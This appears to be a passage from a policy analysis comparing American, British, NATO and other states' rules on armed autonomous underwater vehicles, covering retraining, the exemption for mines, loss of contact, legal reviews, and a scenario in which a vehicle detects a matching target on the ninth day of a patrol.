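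The directive's rules on retraining are in tension. It requires tests to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram the software on new data, partly so that they can correct bad behaviour. It also requires them to check, after changes, that critical safety features still work. SensorMAX's five-minute updates would easily be fast enough, but it would take longer to show that a new version had not become worse at recognising neutral submarines.

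A modified system needs a new senior review only if it differs "substantially" from the one officials approved. Twenty successive retrainings might each fall below that threshold, even if the last version behaved very differently from the first. A sensible review would limit accumulated change in advance, which the directive permits but does not require. The directive also has no separate rule for a policy that keeps learning during a patrol, when nobody could test the new version before the vehicle used it.

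The American text is firmer on legal reviews than the one the Geneva group adopted in September. It requires lawyers to examine the acquisition, procurement or *modification* of these weapons. But this is national policy, which the Pentagon can change without asking other states.

Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) accepts that the Pentagon is serious about having policies and processes but calls the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security problems that autonomous weapons raise. The accountability criticism is hard to answer for underwater vehicles, because the directive requires auditable technology and data collection but does not require the United States to tell another state that an American weapon may have sunk its submarine.

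### If the vehicle loses contact

The 2012 version expressly required that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform be unable, after losing communications, to select and attack targets that an authorised person had not already selected. The 2023 text no longer contains that sentence and mentions "communications degradation" only in a list of possible causes of failure.

The old rule still applies indirectly, because a weapon that picked a new target after losing contact would no longer be acting as a semi-autonomous weapon. An *autonomous* weapon, however, is not required to stop just because it loses contact.

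If an autonomous weapon cannot complete an attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander intended, the directive requires it to end the attack or obtain more input from an operator before continuing. A vehicle that nobody can reach can only end the attack. For example, it would have to break off if its navigation system could no longer establish whether it was inside its patrol area. If the system could confirm that it was inside, the same rule would let it continue without contacting an operator.

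The strongest textual argument against a long silent patrol comes from the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which the directive incorporates. One of them requires "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". A vehicle that had started following neutral submarines would be demonstrating such behaviour, and nobody on shore could deactivate it. The navy could answer that the vehicle disarms itself when it detects a fault, but it would not detect that its classifier had learned the wrong label. The directive does not require officials to take the principle literally, but those who did would insist on some way to reach the vehicle, such as an expiring permission to fire.

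### Trackers, mines and vehicles that lie in wait

The directive's exclusions matter more under water than in the air. It does not apply to mines, to unarmed platforms, autonomous or not, or to munitions that an operator guides by hand, and it gives wire-guided munitions as an example of the last group. A Mk 48 torpedo that a crew steers through its wire is therefore outside the policy, but if it finishes the attack with its own sonar, the rules for homing weapons seem to fit better.

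An unarmed vehicle can trail a foreign submarine for months without senior review under Directive 3000.09, even if the submarine carries nuclear missiles. Other parts of the government may well have to authorise such a mission, but the directive does not require them to.

The exclusion would be much harder to rely on if a tracker sent its reports directly to an armed vehicle that fired without human input. The Pentagon's general definition of a weapon system includes the related equipment a weapon needs to work, and an armed vehicle that could not find its target alone would need the tracker. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would settle such cases by extending the definition of an autonomous weapon to software that directs weapons, a useful clarification for networks of underwater vehicles. However, the paper also includes any software agent whose actions "can lead to a kill", which might cover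 a program that only classifies sounds for a human crew. Its narrower wording, about selecting and engaging targets, is the better rule.

The directive's exemption for mines is the larger gap. CAPTOR fits the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon, but the rules don't apply to it because it is a mine. They also don't apply to Hammerhead, the mine planned for the Orca. Neither would need the senior review required for a roaming vehicle with the same torpedo.

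The directive does not define "mine", so it could be argued either way whether a vehicle that travels to a spot and waits there is one. Traveling there first does not by itself rule that out. Since the 1980s the US Navy has had the Mk 67, a mine built from an old torpedo, which propels itself into position after a submarine launches it and then lies on the seabed. A vehicle that settled once and stayed until it fired could fairly be called a mine of that kind. One that started moving again to follow a contact, or changed position each week, would look far more like the weapons the directive covers.

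A navy that called a weapon a "mine" to avoid the senior review would take on other duties. Under the 2022 edition of the American naval handbook, the navy may lay armed mines in international waters in peacetime only in self-defence, and it must give notice of them and keep a presence nearby to warn approaching ships. In wartime it must record where its mines are and announce them as soon as military needs permit. A covert weapon that hunts for targets would lose much of its value if its owner had to announce it, so the label is less attractive than the exclusion from review suggests.

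### British policy

Britain's main statement is *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, a defence ministry policy paper of June 2022. It requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A person can provide this by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting its operational parameters beforehand. Because the second option is enough, British policy does not require anyone to be in contact with an underwater vehicle when it fires.

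Ministers have also said that Britain has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop them. That assurance excludes less than it seems to, because British doctrine of 2017 reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that understand higher-level intent. A vehicle needs far less than that to match a sound with a target profile. A House of Lords committee urged the government in December 2023 to adopt a working definition of an autonomous weapon, and the government declined.

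JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, turns the ministry's ethical principles into procedures. The ministry published the first part in November 2024. The document applies to AI across defence, so it would cover an unarmed tracker with learned software, which the American directive would not. Each defence organisation appoints a senior officer responsible for its use of AI, project teams assess and document ethical risks, and riskier projects need approval at a higher level. The document does not set a maximum time out of contact or a minimum accuracy for a classifier, but it does put named people in a position to ask about both.

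Britain, unlike the United States, is a party to the First Additional Protocol and so has a legal duty to review new weapons. Military lawyers at the ministry's doctrine centre in Shrivenham do this during procurement. They consider the weapon's normal or expected use, so an anti-submarine vehicle should pass without much trouble if it can work lawfully in some waters. The lawyers can also attach conditions, such as a limit on where or for how long the vehicle may patrol. Britain does not publish the results, so other governments would learn of such a condition only if Britain told them.

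### NATO, the political declaration and other states

In 2021, NATO's members agreed on six principles for the use of AI in defence: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and mitigation of bias. They kept these principles when they revised the alliance's AI strategy in 2024. Governability includes the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways, which raises the same difficulty for a silent vehicle as the similar American principle. The principles guide national programmes but do not create a NATO authority that could forbid a member to deploy a weapon.

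The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy spread similar ideas beyond the alliance. The United States launched it in February 2023 and issued a revised text that November. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, including Britain, France and Australia but not Russia or China. Endorsing states undertake to conduct legal reviews of weapons, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, and test systems throughout their lives. For systems that keep learning, they should make sure that critical safety features have not degraded, for example through monitoring. This addresses a learned policy that changes at sea more directly than the American directive does, but a silent vehicle is difficult to monitor.

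The declaration is not legally binding, and its standing has been less certain since the administration that drafted it left office in January 2025. There is no public record of an American withdrawal, but according to DefenseScoop, NSPM-11 reversed several of that administration's oversight requirements for military AI. Other governments therefore have less reason to expect Washington to press them to follow the declaration.

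Australia has a practical interest in the question because in 2025 it ordered a fleet of Ghost Shark XLUUVs, which it describes as able to carry out strikes. In a 2019 paper for the Geneva group, it set out a "system of control" in which people exercise control in stages, from design and legal review through training to the orders for a particular mission. This approach supports the idea that control does not require a live link, but it leaves open how much control before launch can make up for having none afterwards.

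French policy is stricter. Following a 2021 opinion from the defence ministry's ethics committee, France rejects fully autonomous lethal weapons but accepts lethal weapons with some autonomous functions if they remain under human command. Its 2022 seabed strategy calls for uncrewed naval vehicles that can reach depths of 6,000 metres, but it covers surveillance and the protection of cables and other seabed installations and does not address permission to fire. In its 2021 position paper on military AI, China calls for human control of weapons in general terms, but it has published no directive explaining how its navy applies this to underwater vehicles.

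### Guidance written for the sea

The naval manuals have rules that apply to these vehicles, but they do not directly address the vehicles' most difficult feature. The American handbook gives uncrewed vehicles in government service sovereign immunity, so other states may not board or seize them, and it follows the 1907 rule on spent torpedoes. Britain's 2004 manual on the law of armed conflict has a similar torpedo rule in its chapter on war at sea, but it dates from before navies had armed underwater vehicles.

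Neither manual has a procedure for an armed vehicle that finds a target while out of contact, and neither NATO nor any of the other states discussed above has published one. Navies may have classified instructions. Officers who plan a patrol from the published rules alone have to combine general rules on autonomy with naval rules that assume a captain on board or a weapon that its crew has just fired.

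### A match on the ninth day

Suppose an officer launches an armed vehicle for a three-week patrol during a war. Its target profile describes one class of enemy submarine, its patrol area is a stretch of deep ocean, and separate software stops it from firing outside that area. On the ninth day, while out of contact, it detects the sound of a submarine that matches the profile.

Under the American directive, this vehicle is an autonomous weapon because its profile specifies only a class of submarine, not a particular one. It may fire if it has passed the senior review or received a waiver, and if the attack stays within its commander's limits. If officials had approved it only as a semi-autonomous weapon, firing would breach the directive even if the target closely matched the profile. British policy is less exact but could also allow the attack, because the ministry could accept the officer's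 choice of profile, area and duration as context-appropriate human involvement.

| | American rules | British rules |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | An autonomous attack without the required approval or a waiver; an attack outside the commander's limits | An attack without context-appropriate human involvement |
| Sent to review | The weapon before development and before fielding; its legality; substantial changes | The weapon's legality; the ethical risks of its AI |
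| Left to the commander | Whether to launch, and the target, area and duration within what the review approved | Whether to launch, and which parameters suit the mission within any conditions from the reviews |

Both countries also forbid attacks that break the law of war, even if the weapon has been approved. The Pentagon's law of war manual makes the people who use a weapon responsible for following that law and does not require the weapon itself to make legal judgements. For the contact on the ninth day, the officer must therefore have judged before launch that a match in those waters would be reliable enough to justify an attack. That judgement would be very hard to defend if neutral submarines of the same class used the area.

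The officer's superiors can set stricter limits than either policy. Their rules of engagement, the orders that tell forces when they may fire, could require the vehicle to surface and request permission, or to hold fire unless it had received renewed permission that day. Governments usually keep such orders secret, so a neutral navy could not tell from public directives whether the vehicle was free to fire.
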